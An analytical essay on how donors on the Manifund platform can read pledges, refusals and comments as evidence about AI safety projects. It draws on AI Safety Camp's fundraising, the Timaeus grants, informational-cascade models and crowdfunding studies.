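Manifund expects far more money soon. It wrote in its fundraising appeal that everyone expects "a lot of Anthropic and OpenAI money" to reach AI safety, and in its July newsletter it described "vast torrents of funding" from Anthropic employees and from the OpenAI Foundation, the charity connected with OpenAI. Manifund has reasons to be optimistic in public, since it was asking for donations in the appeal and encouraging newsletter readers to found companies that might sell to these funders. It did not say how much such donors had already given through the site. Six of the 34 candidates are listed as AI company employees, and Manifund was still only "interested in piloting" budgets that these six would partly fund themselves.

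## What can a visible pledge tell the next donor?

A donor who can't judge AI safety research herself can at least look at who has already pledged. How much she learns depends on why they pledged, and she can seldom tell that from names and amounts alone. Ellen's page for the 11th AI Safety Camp is unusually helpful because so many people gave their reasons there.

Some donors knew AI Safety Camp first-hand. Kanad Chakrabarti, who gave $50, had attended two camps and was taking part in a third. Others worked in the field and could judge the projects on their merits, and Lucius Bushnaq had both kinds of knowledge. Chris Leong gave out of gratitude, "in recognition of the value AI Safety Camp has provided me". His gratitude is good evidence about the camps he attended, but weaker evidence about the next one, which Linda Linsefors would not be organising.

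Friendship is harder to spot because individual donors don't have to explain their gifts. JJ Hepburn praised the camp in a comment with no donation recorded beside it. He volunteered that he had helped organise the fourth edition and later worked with Linsefors elsewhere, and readers could not have allowed for those ties if he hadn't mentioned them.

A pledge can also be based on other people's opinions. Jason, who offered $500, said that he was relying on the alumni's comments and the organisers' case for their past impact. Anyone who had read the same comments learned little more from his pledge. But it isn't always easy to tell when a donor is only repeating others. Kai Williams, who gave $100, began by echoing Chakrabarti but then added first-hand evidence by describing his own time at the camp.

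### Why alumni and funders disagreed about the camp

The camp's page attracted plenty of praise, yet the usual AI safety funders had mostly declined to pay for it. The argument over what this meant began with the 10th edition's fundraiser, when Remmelt and Linsefors (2024), in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, warned that the programme was about to end. (Ellen posts there under his first name.)

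Thomas Kwa, a commenter, thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had declined "for some good reason". Colleagues had told him that the camp used to be good, but he saw no particular reason to think it still was. MATS had become more prestigious, so he expected it to attract the strongest applicants. Only two of the papers the camp listed were from after 2021, and neither had appeared at a top conference. He also pointed out that the organisers had commissioned their own impact assessment.

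That assessment came from Arb Research, whose preliminary estimate was that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000. Another reason for caution is that the camp lists Arb among the organisations that grew out of its own conversations. But the organisers said they had asked for an honest evaluation, and that Arb had given the work to someone with no connection to the camp.

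Oliver Habryka had assessed an actual application from the camp on behalf of the Long-Term Future Fund. He was unexcited by almost all the research directions and research leads for the coming edition. He gave his opinion of the leads more weight because the camp was moving to a format that depended more on them. He considered funding only the few teams he liked, but they were too small a fraction of the camp. He still felt good about the fund's grants to earlier camps, but he thought past results were a poor guide because the research leads had become markedly worse.

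The most detailed reply came from the private donor who had sent the camp €5,000. He posted as "Laplace" and described the same route as Bushnaq, from the 2022 camp to a job at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They are probably the same person, so counting them as two supporters would probably count one opinion twice. He argued that MATS could not have replaced the camp for him, and said that four of the six people on his team at Apollo had attended a camp. The papers didn't worry him because the camp had listed only eight. By that count it had produced six in its first four years and two in the next two, which is too few to show a decline.

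He also said that the competence of AI safety funders in general had not impressed him, so a refusal from them was not strong evidence. Someone who had decided against the camp agreed on this point. This person wrote that few funders remained after FTX collapsed, and that other people's success or failure in getting grants only slightly changed their own opinion of a project.

The two sides disagreed less than the tone of the thread suggests. Habryka, Kwa and Bushnaq all thought the early camps had been good, but they disagreed about whether that record still applied after the format changed. Bushnaq's camp had established mentors, while the new projects came from much less experienced people. After a brief look, he thought the new projects seemed no worse than the ones in his year, which surprised him.

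Habryka was also judging the projects, while alumni were judging what the camp had done for them, which Linsefors argued was where most of its value lay. She explained on the 11th edition's page that the organisers accepted any project that met a minimum standard, so she expected people to disagree sharply about which ones were worthwhile. A weak project could still teach its team a lot. Leong donated but agreed with part of the criticism. He thought newcomers would develop better judgement if the camp filtered its projects more, and Linsefors answered that it already required each project to have a sensible account of its impact.

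Alumni know whether the organisers were helpful, whether their team held together, and what they did afterwards, but they can only guess, as several did, what they would have done without the camp. Linsefors admitted she was unsure how far the most successful alumni would have succeeded anyway. A funder sees rival applications and the plans for the coming edition, and may also hear complaints that nobody would write on a fundraising page. During the 11th edition's appeal, Habryka said many people close to the camp had told him it had got worse. Bushnaq, who was also close to the camp and had heard nothing like that, replied that this gave him serious pause and asked for details, which might change his decision. About ten months later, he gave another $5,000, citing the camp's track record.

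Donation pages are especially poor at showing disappointment. Linsefors, an organiser, told Kwa that one participant in the previous camp regretted joining because they could have better spent the time learning other things. This regret is on the public record only because Linsefors was candid about it.

Another commenter, William Kiely, asked whether alumni could fund the camp themselves, since they were in the best position to evaluate it. Linsefors replied that the organisers had asked them and received some donations. Up to 381 people had taken part by then, counting the edition in progress. If each had given $100, the camp would have raised $38,100, well above its $28,000 minimum, but donations did not approach that scale. Many alumni were students or between jobs, so those who didn't give were not necessarily dissatisfied, but a few warm comments don't show what the other 370 or so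 thought.

### A refusal and two pledges in numbers

Bayes' rule is a standard way to combine evidence that points in different directions. It starts with the odds that a proposal is good and multiplies them by how much likelier the new evidence is for a good proposal than for a bad one:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if good ÷ chance of the evidence if bad)

The numbers in this example are invented. A donor initially gives a proposal a 50% chance of being good, which is odds of 1 to 1. An expert then refuses to fund it. The donor believes he funds 60% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones, so he refuses 40% of the good and 80% of the bad. Because he is half as likely to refuse a good proposal as a bad one, her odds fall to 1 to 2, or 33%.

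Next, a former participant pledges. The donor thinks this is 1.5 times as likely if the proposal is good as if it isn't, so she raises her estimate of the chance that it is good to 43%. How much another pledge should change that estimate depends on where it came from.

| What the donor has seen | Odds, good to bad | Chance it is good |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The expert's refusal | 1 to 2 | 33% |
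| The refusal and one pledge | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| The refusal and two independent pledges | 9 to 8 | 53% |
| The refusal, one pledge and a copy of it | 3 to 4 | 43% |

The copied pledge adds no evidence about the proposal's quality, because the second person would have pledged after seeing the first pledge whether the proposal was good or bad. Fifty people copying one alumnus therefore can't outweigh the expert here, although two honest alumni who have never met can.

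Refusals, too, are weaker evidence when they rest on one person's judgement. If three experts like the one in the example had each rejected the proposal independently, the chance would fall from 50% to 11%. If one of them had decided for all three, it would fall only to 33%. The camp's case in 2024 was closer to the second. According to its organisers, Habryka was the main evaluator for both the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The organisers had not applied to Open Philanthropy's main programmes and had only sent it a brief request to replace money lost with FTX. Open Philanthropy's staff later confirmed that they had evaluated the camp and decided against it, so Habryka's was not the only unfavourable judgement. But an outsider who saw that three large funders had not funded the camp could easily have assumed that each had rejected it independently.

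A funder who hasn't given may never have read the proposal. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the expert in the example read it, and the donor knows only that he hasn't funded it. She would see no grant from him for 70% of good proposals and 90% of bad ones. The chance that this one is good would fall only to 44%, compared with 33% if she knew he had read it and declined.

Funders refuse some projects for financial reasons. Ellen reported that the Survival and Flourishing Fund partly attributed one refusal to being swamped by about 100 projects, and that one piece of feedback came from "a big believer in this project". This is a secondhand account from the applicant, who had an interest in the outcome. After different evaluators had looked at the camp, the same fund made its matching offer, which Ellen mentioned in his final report on the 10th edition, on Manifund. By then, donors could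 see that an institution had approved of the camp, which earlier donors could not.

A count of pledges also leaves out the people who didn't pledge, and they are evidence too. Suppose that 3% of a programme's former participants would pledge if it were good and 2% if it were bad. Each pledge is then 1.5 times as likely for a good programme, as in the example. With 400 former participants, a good programme should get about 12 pledges and a bad one about 8. If 12 people pledge, a donor who started at 50% should go up to about 71%. If only 8 do, she should go down to about 32%, even if all eight write glowing comments. On the 11th camp's page, eight donors described having taken part. The camp can't be scored this way because nobody knows the real rates at which happy and unhappy alumni give, but a reader who sees only the eight comments will probably overrate them.

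### How copying can mislead a crowd

Two papers from 1992 explain how sensible people can end up ignoring what they know. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. General opinion slightly favours A, but 99 of the 100 have private information that B is better, and one has private information that A is better. If that one person chooses first and goes to A, the second person can infer that the first had information favouring A. This cancels out her own information favouring B, so she follows general opinion and also goes to A. The third person can't tell that the second had any doubts, so she goes to A too, as does everyone after her.

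*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives a general account of this behaviour and names it an informational cascade. In its model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each has a private impression that is more often right than wrong, and can see earlier choices but not the impressions behind them. A cascade begins when the earlier choices outweigh any impression the next person could have. From then on, everyone makes the same choice whatever their own impression, so people who come later learn nothing from those choices.

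Suppose a proposal starts with a 50% chance of being good, and each donor's private impression is right two times in three. Each donor pledges if she thinks the proposal is more likely good than bad, and tosses a coin if the odds are even. The first donor follows her impression. If she pledges, the second pledges too if he likes the proposal, and otherwise tosses a coin. After two pledges, an observer should think there is a 71% chance that the proposal is good. A third donor who dislikes it still puts the chance above 50% after taking the two pledges into account, so she pledges. Every later donor also pledges regardless of impression, so the right estimate is still 71% when the page lists 40 supporters.

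The same thing can happen with refusals. In this example, the crowd eventually settles on the wrong answer 29% of the time. One donor deciding alone would be wrong 33% of the time, so the other donors add almost nothing to accuracy. If all 40 had written down their impressions before seeing anyone else's, the majority would nearly always have been right.

The camp had something like the second kind of cascade. One former participant wrote that they had met dozens of people at conferences who thought the camp was great, didn't know why it lacked money, and thought somewhat less of it as a result. If enough of them held back for that reason, the next person would have seen even less money pledged and drawn the same conclusion. This account shows that the later hesitation added little evidence to the original refusals, but it doesn't prove that those refusals were mistaken.

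Cascades are also fragile, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch stress, because they rest on so little information. The page with 40 supporters has a true estimate of 71%. If an expert like the one in the earlier example publicly explains why he refused, the estimate falls to 56%. The next donor who dislikes the proposal then estimates 38% and keeps her money, despite the 40 pledges.

### What Jason's condition could protect him from

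The cascade models assume that people are committed once they choose. On Manifund, a pledge is conditional until the project reaches its minimum, so a donor has less reason to hold back just because others have. *Information Cascades and Threshold Implementation* (Cong and Xiao, 2024) adds an all-or-nothing threshold to the standard model.

Suppose the first two donors have declined and the third likes the proposal. Without a threshold, she would assume the others knew something and decline as well. With one, she pays only if many later people also pledge, and their support would be evidence that the proposal is good. So she can follow her own impression and leave the final decision to whoever completes the total, whom Cong and Xiao call the gatekeeper. Her pledge also shows the next person what she thought. Donors therefore don't keep declining just because earlier ones did, as they can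 in the ordinary model. Once enough people have pledged, later donors may still pledge just because others have, but in a very large crowd the good projects get funded and the bad ones don't.

Jason reasoned similarly about the 11th camp. His $500 offer depended on others together offering about 30 times as much, so he was using their future decisions as a check on his own.

The check works only if those people form their own opinions. Suppose Jason thought the camp had a 33% chance of being good, and ten people then completed the minimum after looking into it separately. If each of their pledges is 1.5 times as likely for a good camp as for a bad one, the chance rises to about 97%, leaving aside anybody who looked and said nothing. If one person with only as much evidence as each of the ten had pledges the whole sum, the chance rises to 43%, even though the page shows the same total.

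The actual case was somewhere in between. Jason's pledge must have been among the first 17, which came to $7,980, so the other 16 donors had offered about 15 times his $500, not 30 times. Mont's large gift made up the rest. He may well have formed his own view, but this meant that nearly half of the condition Jason was relying on was met by one person. The other 16 weren't all independent either, since Chen, for one, was mostly deferring to what he had read.

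The condition did protect Jason in a simpler way, since his $500 could not go to a camp with too little money to do anything. One large gift would provide that protection as well as thirty small ones.

Manifund also differs from Cong and Xiao's model in what donors can see. In the model, donors act in turn, so a later donor knows how many earlier ones declined. Visitors to a Manifund page can see the pledges, but not how many people read the proposal and left without pledging.

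Chen may have misread even the pledges he could see. He thought the 11th camp had less support than the 10th, which had raised about $60,000, but he was comparing an open fundraiser with a finished one. Ellen checked the dates on his email notifications and replied that donations were arriving faster than the year before.

### A comment with reasons and a bare amount

Chen said he gave his $1,000 "to signal support". Without his comment, other donors might reasonably have taken the pledge as an endorsement from a Manifund founder who sees a great many proposals. The comment showed that it was much weaker evidence than that, because he did not know the organisers or many past participants. He also wanted to reward people for good work they had already done (retroactive funding), which is a fair reason to give but not a prediction about the next camp. His comment gave a donor who had already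 read the testimonials enough information to see that she could ignore his pledge almost entirely.

He also listed his doubts, which let the organisers answer them. When he wondered whether Linsefors's departure was a bad sign, she replied that she was tired of organising the same event, that this was normal for her, and that she would be sad if the camp ended. He was also reluctant to support projects that aim to stop or pause AI development. Ellen said there were about five of these and roughly five times as many others, so a donor with the same reservation could estimate that about a sixth of the projects would bother her. A donor who wants AI development to slow down might see the same figure as a reason to give. Neither donor could have learned anything about how well the camp was run from an unexplained refusal by someone with Chen's views.

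On the main question, why funders weren't more enthusiastic, Ellen said that the organisers were often confused too. He thought the two worst editions were the third, when he was burned out, and the fourth, which had to move online at short notice because of Covid. Yet the following year the camp received $85,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund and $35,000 from another source. This suggests that grants didn't closely follow quality as he judged it, although the funders may have been funding the plans they saw rather than the edition just finished.

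A comment can be useful even if the person who wrote it hasn't donated. Marcel Mir, who has no recorded donation, described joining the ninth camp straight after a law degree. His team designed a way for companies to meet a European transparency rule about the data used to train AI, and submitted it to an official consultation. He was about to start work at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organisation in Brussels. Somebody deciding whether to give $5,000 could check most of this in an afternoon, but still couldn't learn how typical he was. The comment also took him only a few minutes to write, whereas a donor who gives $1,000 has at least shown that he would rather the camp had the money than keep it for another cause.

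Specific reasons also make copying easier to detect. If three donors cite the same blog post, a reader can count it once, but if one describes a project, another the organisers' accounts and a third her own experience of dropping out, the reader has three separate things to weigh. A reader who sees only the amounts can't tell these cases apart. Makiievskyi gave straight after Mont and didn't explain why. He may have taken Mont's gift as a recommendation, or he may have decided long before.

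## Is there evidence that public contributions identify good projects?

Early public support for a project could attract money from later funders, and it could also be a sign that the project will turn out well. These are different claims, since a fashionable project can collect many donations and achieve nothing, but people often confuse them. There is fair evidence that early support attracts money, and much thinner evidence that it predicts good work. Most of the evidence Manifund offers for the second claim actually supports the first.

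### Timaeus and its first grants

When Manifund introduced its 2025 regrantors, it cited a research group called Timaeus as an example of what public grants can do. It wrote that early comments by regrantors Evan Hubinger (a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic) and Ryan Kidd had "likely helped" Timaeus raise more money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

In the summer of 2023, Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues asked for money for a six-month project on "developmental interpretability". They thought neural networks acquire much of their internal structure in sudden steps during training, and that studying those steps could make the finished networks easier to understand. The project was meant to test whether the approach was worth pursuing.

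Four regrantors gave the project $143,200, according to *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025), a new Manifund staff member's review of past grants. Hubinger was the main funder, and Kidd, Marcus Abramovitch and Rachel Weinberg gave the rest. Hoogland's Manifund profile lists eight gifts to the project, totaling $144,650, the largest being $100,000. Everyone else gave about $1,500, or 1% of the money, so the case can be evidence about regrantors' judgement but offers almost none about the public's.

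Later that year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) recommended a much larger grant of $426,000 for Timaeus, and listed another $29,400 from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that ran at the same time. Jaan Tallinn was the largest funder of both. Richardson gives the later funding as $500,000, but the fund's figures add up to $455,400.

The order of events fits Manifund's claim. The regrants began in August, Timaeus announced its launch in October, and the larger grant came later in the autumn. Hoogland also supports the claim, telling Richardson that other funders could easily see who was backing the work and why, and that he was "pretty sure" this had played a significant role in the later grants. He had dealt with those funders and may know things that outsiders don't, but he was also thanking a donor in an article that asked readers to fund more regranting.

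### What else the later funder could have known

According to its original Manifund proposal, Timaeus had already sent similar but broader applications to Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Their evaluators would have read about the project even if no regrantor had given anything.

Some people connected with the fund had probably already formed a good opinion of the team. Hoogland and his colleagues had run a summit on singular learning theory, the mathematics behind their proposal, with about 40 people in the room and 140 online. The fund's announcement lists a $20,000 speculation grant for "SLT Summit organizers". The fund commits speculation grants before its evaluators have finished. This one is undated, so it may have come before or after Hubinger's comment. Lightspeed also recommended $50,900 for a separate developmental interpretability project, so interest in the idea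 extended beyond one application.

Hubinger's support would also have been easy to discover without Manifund. He had mentored Hoogland at MATS, and Timaeus named him as an adviser in its launch post. His opinion is worth taking seriously because he knew the team far better than most donors could, but he was not an independent judge.

In a field this small, a recommendation may reach a funder privately before anyone reads it on a website. Hoogland later privately recommended a former employee's project to Jueyan Zhang of AISTOF, who funded it. Hoogland then explained his reasons in a comment on Manifund and disclosed that he had employed the applicant. Someone who saw only the page might wrongly think the comment had led to the grant.

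The regrants could also have helped Timaeus simply by providing money. Hoogland said they let the team start months earlier than it otherwise would have. By the October launch it had finished a round of hiring, and an organisation with staff is more credible than a plan. This would be a real benefit of early funding, but Timaeus would have gained just as much from it if Hubinger had given anonymously and written nothing.

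Early funding can also lead a later funder to give less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund set its grant amounts after Lightspeed had set its own, to avoid giving too much to anyone who had applied to both. By the same reasoning, the $143,200 from Manifund was a reason to give Timaeus less. If the regrants increased the fund's grant, what the evaluators learned from them or from the team's progress must have outweighed this reason.

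The fund's announcement doesn't explain any of its recommendations, but it says the process favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, even if others aren't. A single evaluator could therefore have made a large difference, whether because Hubinger's comment persuaded them or because they had enjoyed the summit.

Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have received the later money anyway, though this was "not guaranteed". That seems right. Leech's survey of AI safety research is a better documented example, because the later funder himself confirmed how he had heard about the proposal. For Timaeus, the confirmation comes from the recipient and Manifund.

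### Whether the regrantors were right about the research

Hoogland called the first project "a major success" in his final report. He wrote that the theory's main predictions had held up in several settings, and listed papers on two of the problems the team had promised to study. One part of the plan, sorting a network's weights by the role they play in each sudden step, was unfinished. Richardson agreed that the approach had proved worthwhile but admitted that he was not well placed to judge the research.

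The second project had a more mixed result. In Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, the team proposed to apply its methods to practical safety problems. Hoogland later reported that it had asked for $670,000 and received $80,680. None of the four planned studies went quite as described:

- Work on better tests of AI models fed into a later paper, but the team never published the study itself.
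- The team did not build its planned detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. Someone else succeeded with a closely related method.
- Work on how models might learn to deceive became a position paper and led to further research.
- The team did not carry out a study of a technique for getting round models' safety training.

Hoogland blamed a lack of funding and the usual changes of priority, and apologised for reporting more than a year after the work had stopped. His report is candid, and calling the project a failure would be unfair because donors had supplied only 12% of the budget. The shortfall also suggests that a good reputation can attract only a limited amount of money. Timaeus had respected backers and a successful first project, but it raised less on Manifund the second time. Its other funding came from grantmakers and the UK government's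 AI Security Institute.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) makes a much stronger claim for the first grant. In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Manifund estimates what the 2023 donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. This gives a 53-fold return, which would turn the regrantors' $143,000 into $7.6 million. Manifund points out that this is more than the $5.2 million it had spent on regranting in total.

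Manifund more or less admits that the 20% is a guess. About half of Resolution's founding team came from the AI Security Institute, including Geoffrey Irving, who may deserve some of the credit. If Timaeus deserved 10%, the imaginary stake would be worth $3.8 million, less than the whole regranting budget. The comparison favours Manifund only if Timaeus deserves about 14% or more. Manifund also assumes that a charity would have sold the same share of itself every year.

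A more basic difficulty is that the calculation measures money raised rather than what projects achieved. A startup's valuation can also rise because of fashion, but the company eventually has to make a profit. A larger grant to a charity shows that another funder thinks highly of it, and that funder may have been influenced by the first. To the extent that regrantors' comments attract later funders, the later funding can't be an independent check on whether the regrantors were right.

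Coefficient Giving's decision deserves more weight than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's, because Coefficient Giving had nearly three years of published research to examine. But the decision still reflects an opinion about work whose value depends largely on AI systems that don't exist yet.

### An experiment in which every project was equally good

A field experiment from 1999 shows that early money can attract later money without revealing anything about quality. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, describe running the experiment as part of the University of Central Florida's fundraising campaign for a new centre for environmental policy. They wrote to 3,000 well-off households that had given to charity before, and asked them to help buy $3,000 computers for the centre's researchers.

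The researchers divided the households at random into six groups of 500 and asked each group to fund a different computer. In the letters, they told two groups that the university had already obtained 10% of the cost, two groups 33% and two groups 67%. If donations fell short of the target, one group at each level would get its money back, and the other group's money would go towards the centre's other expenses. The letters were otherwise the same. The table combines the two groups at each level.

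| Share of the cost already obtained | Households that gave | Average gift | Total given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7% | $15.42 | $581 |
| 33% | 6.4% | $26.12 | $1,668 |
| 67% | 8.2% | $39.87 | $3,260 |

Households gave more than five times as much when the university already had two thirds of the money, because more of them gave and their gifts were larger. The computers were equally useful, and the researchers had decided which groups would see a large sum, so anyone who took that sum as evidence of a better computer was mistaken.

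The households may have had other reasons to respond. With $2,000 already in hand, a group needed only $1,000 more, so each gift was more likely to complete the purchase. The economist James Andreoni has a theory that early money works by removing the risk that everyone holds back because they expect everyone else to. But a promised refund should also remove that risk, and early money had just as strong an effect in the groups that were promised one. Gifts in those groups rose from $379 at the lowest level of early money to $1,775 at the highest. List and Lucking-Reiley therefore find promise in another theory, that donors who are unsure about a charity treat early gifts as a sign of quality. They also suggest that people may take a large early sum as a hint about how much to give. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

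The refund had a smaller effect, raising total gifts by 21% through larger gifts rather than more donors. Two of the three groups with a refund missed their targets, so the centre had to return their money, a risk that Manifund's proposers also face. It kept $1,775 from the third group, compared with all $2,492 from the groups without a refund.

The basic result probably applies to Manifund, where a page showing $60,000 already pledged is likely to attract more money than one showing nothing. The effect may be much larger or smaller, though. The Florida donors were strangers who received a letter about a modest purchase, and the letter didn't say who had provided the first money. Donors on Manifund can see who has given, read their reasons and ask questions. A large gift from Hubinger might impress them more than an anonymous sum would, or less if they knew that he advised the recipient.

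### Lenders who learned from one another

Testing whether a crowd's choices predict anything requires a measurable outcome. Loans have one, since borrowers either repay them or don't. *Rational Herding in Microloan Markets* (Zhang and Liu, 2012) examined Prosper, an American website where many individuals each lend part of the money a borrower requests. Prosper was then the largest site of its kind in the United States, with more than a million people registered by September 2011, according to *The Wisdom of Crowdfunding*, Juanjuan Zhang's Boston Fed article about the research.

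Zhang and Liu followed loan requests as money came in. Requests that already had a lot of funding tended to attract more, but this alone doesn't show that lenders influenced one another. A borrower with a convincing story will attract lenders on both Monday and Tuesday, even if Tuesday's lenders never look at Monday's total. Earlier funding still attracted later funding after the researchers controlled statistically for lasting differences between requests, including ones they couldn't observe directly, and allowed for the fact that a nearly complete loan is more likely to go ahead.

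The lenders considered what might have attracted earlier lenders to a loan, rather than simply copying them. When many people had lent to a borrower with a poor credit grade, later lenders seem to have inferred that the others had noticed something good, and the crowd influenced them more. When friends had endorsed the borrower, the crowd influenced them less, because the endorsements could explain its support. Zhang and Liu also found that following the crowd in this way predicted repayment better than plain imitation did.

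This is the best evidence here that a crowd's visible choices can contain useful information, and the lenders' reasoning would be sensible on Manifund too. A donor should give more weight to a $5,000 gift from a sceptic with no connection to the project than to the same gift from the applicant's former mentor. Chen made a similar point in Richardson's review, writing that a regrant to a well-known organisation "doesn't signal much", because people already have an opinion of it.

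But Prosper's lenders had advantages that AI safety donors lack. They lost their own money if they chose badly, and they found out within a few years. With so many loans, both the lenders and the researchers who studied them could learn which signs to trust. Someone who gives $200 to an interpretability project may never learn whether it reduced the risk from AI, even if she keeps giving for ten years. Prosper's lenders were also mostly strangers to one another. When a dozen AI safety donors have been to the same conferences and read the same comments, their agreement provides much less independent information, for the same reasons as in a cascade.

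### Theatre audiences and science donors

Theatre is closer to AI safety because quality in both is partly a matter of judgement. In their 2016 paper *Wisdom or Madness?*, Ethan Mollick and Ramana Nanda (not the regrantor Neel Nanda) compared the crowd on Kickstarter with a panel of national experts. They chose theatre because they thought ordinary backers and experts might well want different things.

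The crowd and the experts agreed more than one might have expected. Where they disagreed, the crowd had usually funded a project that the experts would have turned down. Mollick and Nanda found no difference in outcomes between the projects that only the crowd liked and those that the experts liked too, which suggests that the experts would have missed some good plays.

AI Safety Camp's supporters could fairly cite this result, since they also funded something that professional funders had declined. But Kickstarter's theatre backers are often the audience, and their enjoyment is much of a play's purpose. Former camp participants are similarly well placed to judge whether the camp helped their careers, but not whether its research makes AI safer. Comparing outcomes also requires finished projects, so it can't reveal much about plays that the crowd refused and nobody staged. This makes it better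 evidence about experts' mistakes than about the crowd's.

Crowdfunding for scientific research is the closest match to Manifund, though studies of it have mostly looked at who gets funded. In 2019, Henry Sauermann, Chiara Franzoni and Kourosh Shafi reported on more than 700 campaigns on Experiment.com, a crowdfunding site for science. Students and junior researchers were more likely to reach their targets than senior scientists, and women were more likely than men. A scientist's earlier publications had little to do with whether a campaign reached its target.

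Without knowing what the research produced, nobody can tell whether this is a good or bad sign for crowdfunding. Established grantmakers may rely too much on publications, in which case a crowd that ignores them could find talented people earlier. Or the crowd may be rewarding people for having charm, energy and many friends. The projects on Experiment.com were also small, and a student who needs a few thousand dollars may be a better bet than a professor who needs the same amount.

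Unlike either crowd, many of Manifund's larger donors work in AI safety, and Manifund chose its regrantors because it thinks they have good judgement. They might choose better projects than Experiment.com's donors do, but evidence about theatregoers and lenders can't show this.

### What Manifund's records could show

Manifund publishes an unusual amount of information, but its dashboard of regrants doesn't show project outcomes. To find out whether a project succeeded, readers have to check its page for a final report. There may not be one, and if there is, the recipient wrote it.

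Recipients know their projects best, and some of them are frank. Hoogland listed the studies that his team had not done, and Ellen's final report on the 10th AI Safety Camp broke down its costs. But a recipient who expects to ask for money again has a reason to emphasise what went well, and nobody is paid to check. Even an honest report may come too early to include a project's most important result, which could be something that a trainee does five years later or the discovery that a theory is wrong.

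Manifund's reviews go further than the final reports, but Manifund chose which grants to include. It cited six successes to argue for its 2026 regranting programme, with Timaeus at the top. To help choose them, it asked Claude Cowork, an AI tool made by Anthropic, to rank its regrants in retrospect, then used the tool's first five choices and its eighth. The descriptions emphasise later funding. For example, the philosopher Rob Long received $7,200 for five weeks of work on whether AI systems could be conscious, and later founded an organisation that has raised more than $2 million.

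These may well have been excellent grants, but regrantors had backed 201 projects by then, and some would have done very well even if the regrantors had no special skill. If 3% of projects like these become great successes whoever funds them, we would expect about six among 201. Manifund has already argued that giving is "hits-based", meaning that a few great successes can make up for many disappointments. This is a fair argument for funding risky projects, but it doesn't show that regrantors are better than anyone else at finding the few that succeed.

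Richardson's review is more balanced, discussing three favourite grants and three that he thought were poor fits for the programme. The poor fits received $550,000 from regrantors, nearly three times the roughly $189,000 that went to the favourites. He mostly questioned whether the poor fits suited regranting, not their results. One was Dan Hendrycks's $250,000 grant to a publication run by his own organisation. Hendrycks disputed its inclusion because the publication was only a few weeks old, and suggested that Manifund look at his earlier grant for a test of AI models' hazardous knowledge. That grant appears among the six successes in 2026.

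Even a finished project with a public audience can be hard to evaluate. The 2024 survey of AI safety research, one of Richardson's favourites, received about half as many upvotes on the forum LessWrong as the previous edition. He found this slightly disappointing, but pointed out that an update can be less eye-catching and just as necessary. Neel Nanda, who had provided the survey's minimum funding, was less enthusiastic about the grant than Richardson. Since the funder and the reviewer disagreed about a document that anyone can read, they are unlikely to agree more closely about a grant that supports a year of someone's career.

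Another problem is that money helps projects succeed. Suppose a hundred equally good teams apply and a regrantor chooses fifty of them by tossing a coin. If 60% of the funded teams produce something useful, compared with 30% of the others, her projects will have succeeded twice as often as the ones she turned down, even though she chose them at random.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, may be an example of funders identifying a good project. It had been running part-time on $35,000 a year when two regrantors gave it a total of $37,000, and its audience then grew from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers. Joel Becker, one of the regrantors, had argued that other donors were nervous about China, and he may have spotted an opportunity they had missed. But the money also let the founder spend less time on paid consulting, and public interest in Chinese AI rose sharply after the company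 DeepSeek became famous in January 2025. Because the funding and the timing could also explain the growth, the subscriber figures don't show whether the regrantors had good judgement.

The best comparison would be with projects that Manifund's donors turned down, but there is almost no record of what happened to them. A proposer whose pledges went back to the donors has no grant to report on. The researcher who wanted to analyse the impact of AI safety organisations may have dropped the idea, found the money elsewhere or done a smaller version unpaid. Donors would have reason to doubt their judgement if most refused projects succeeded, but if most failed, it might be because donors had judged well or because the projects had no money.

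None of this evidence compares the public's choices with the regrantors'. Richardson's review and Manifund's list of successes both cover only regrants. A comparison would be difficult even with good data on outcomes, because regrantors and individuals often fund the same project, and regrantors usually provide most of the money. Projects funded mainly by the public, like AI Safety Camp, may also have sought public donations because institutions had refused them. If they did worse on average, the public might still have chosen the best of the projects that institutions left unfunded.
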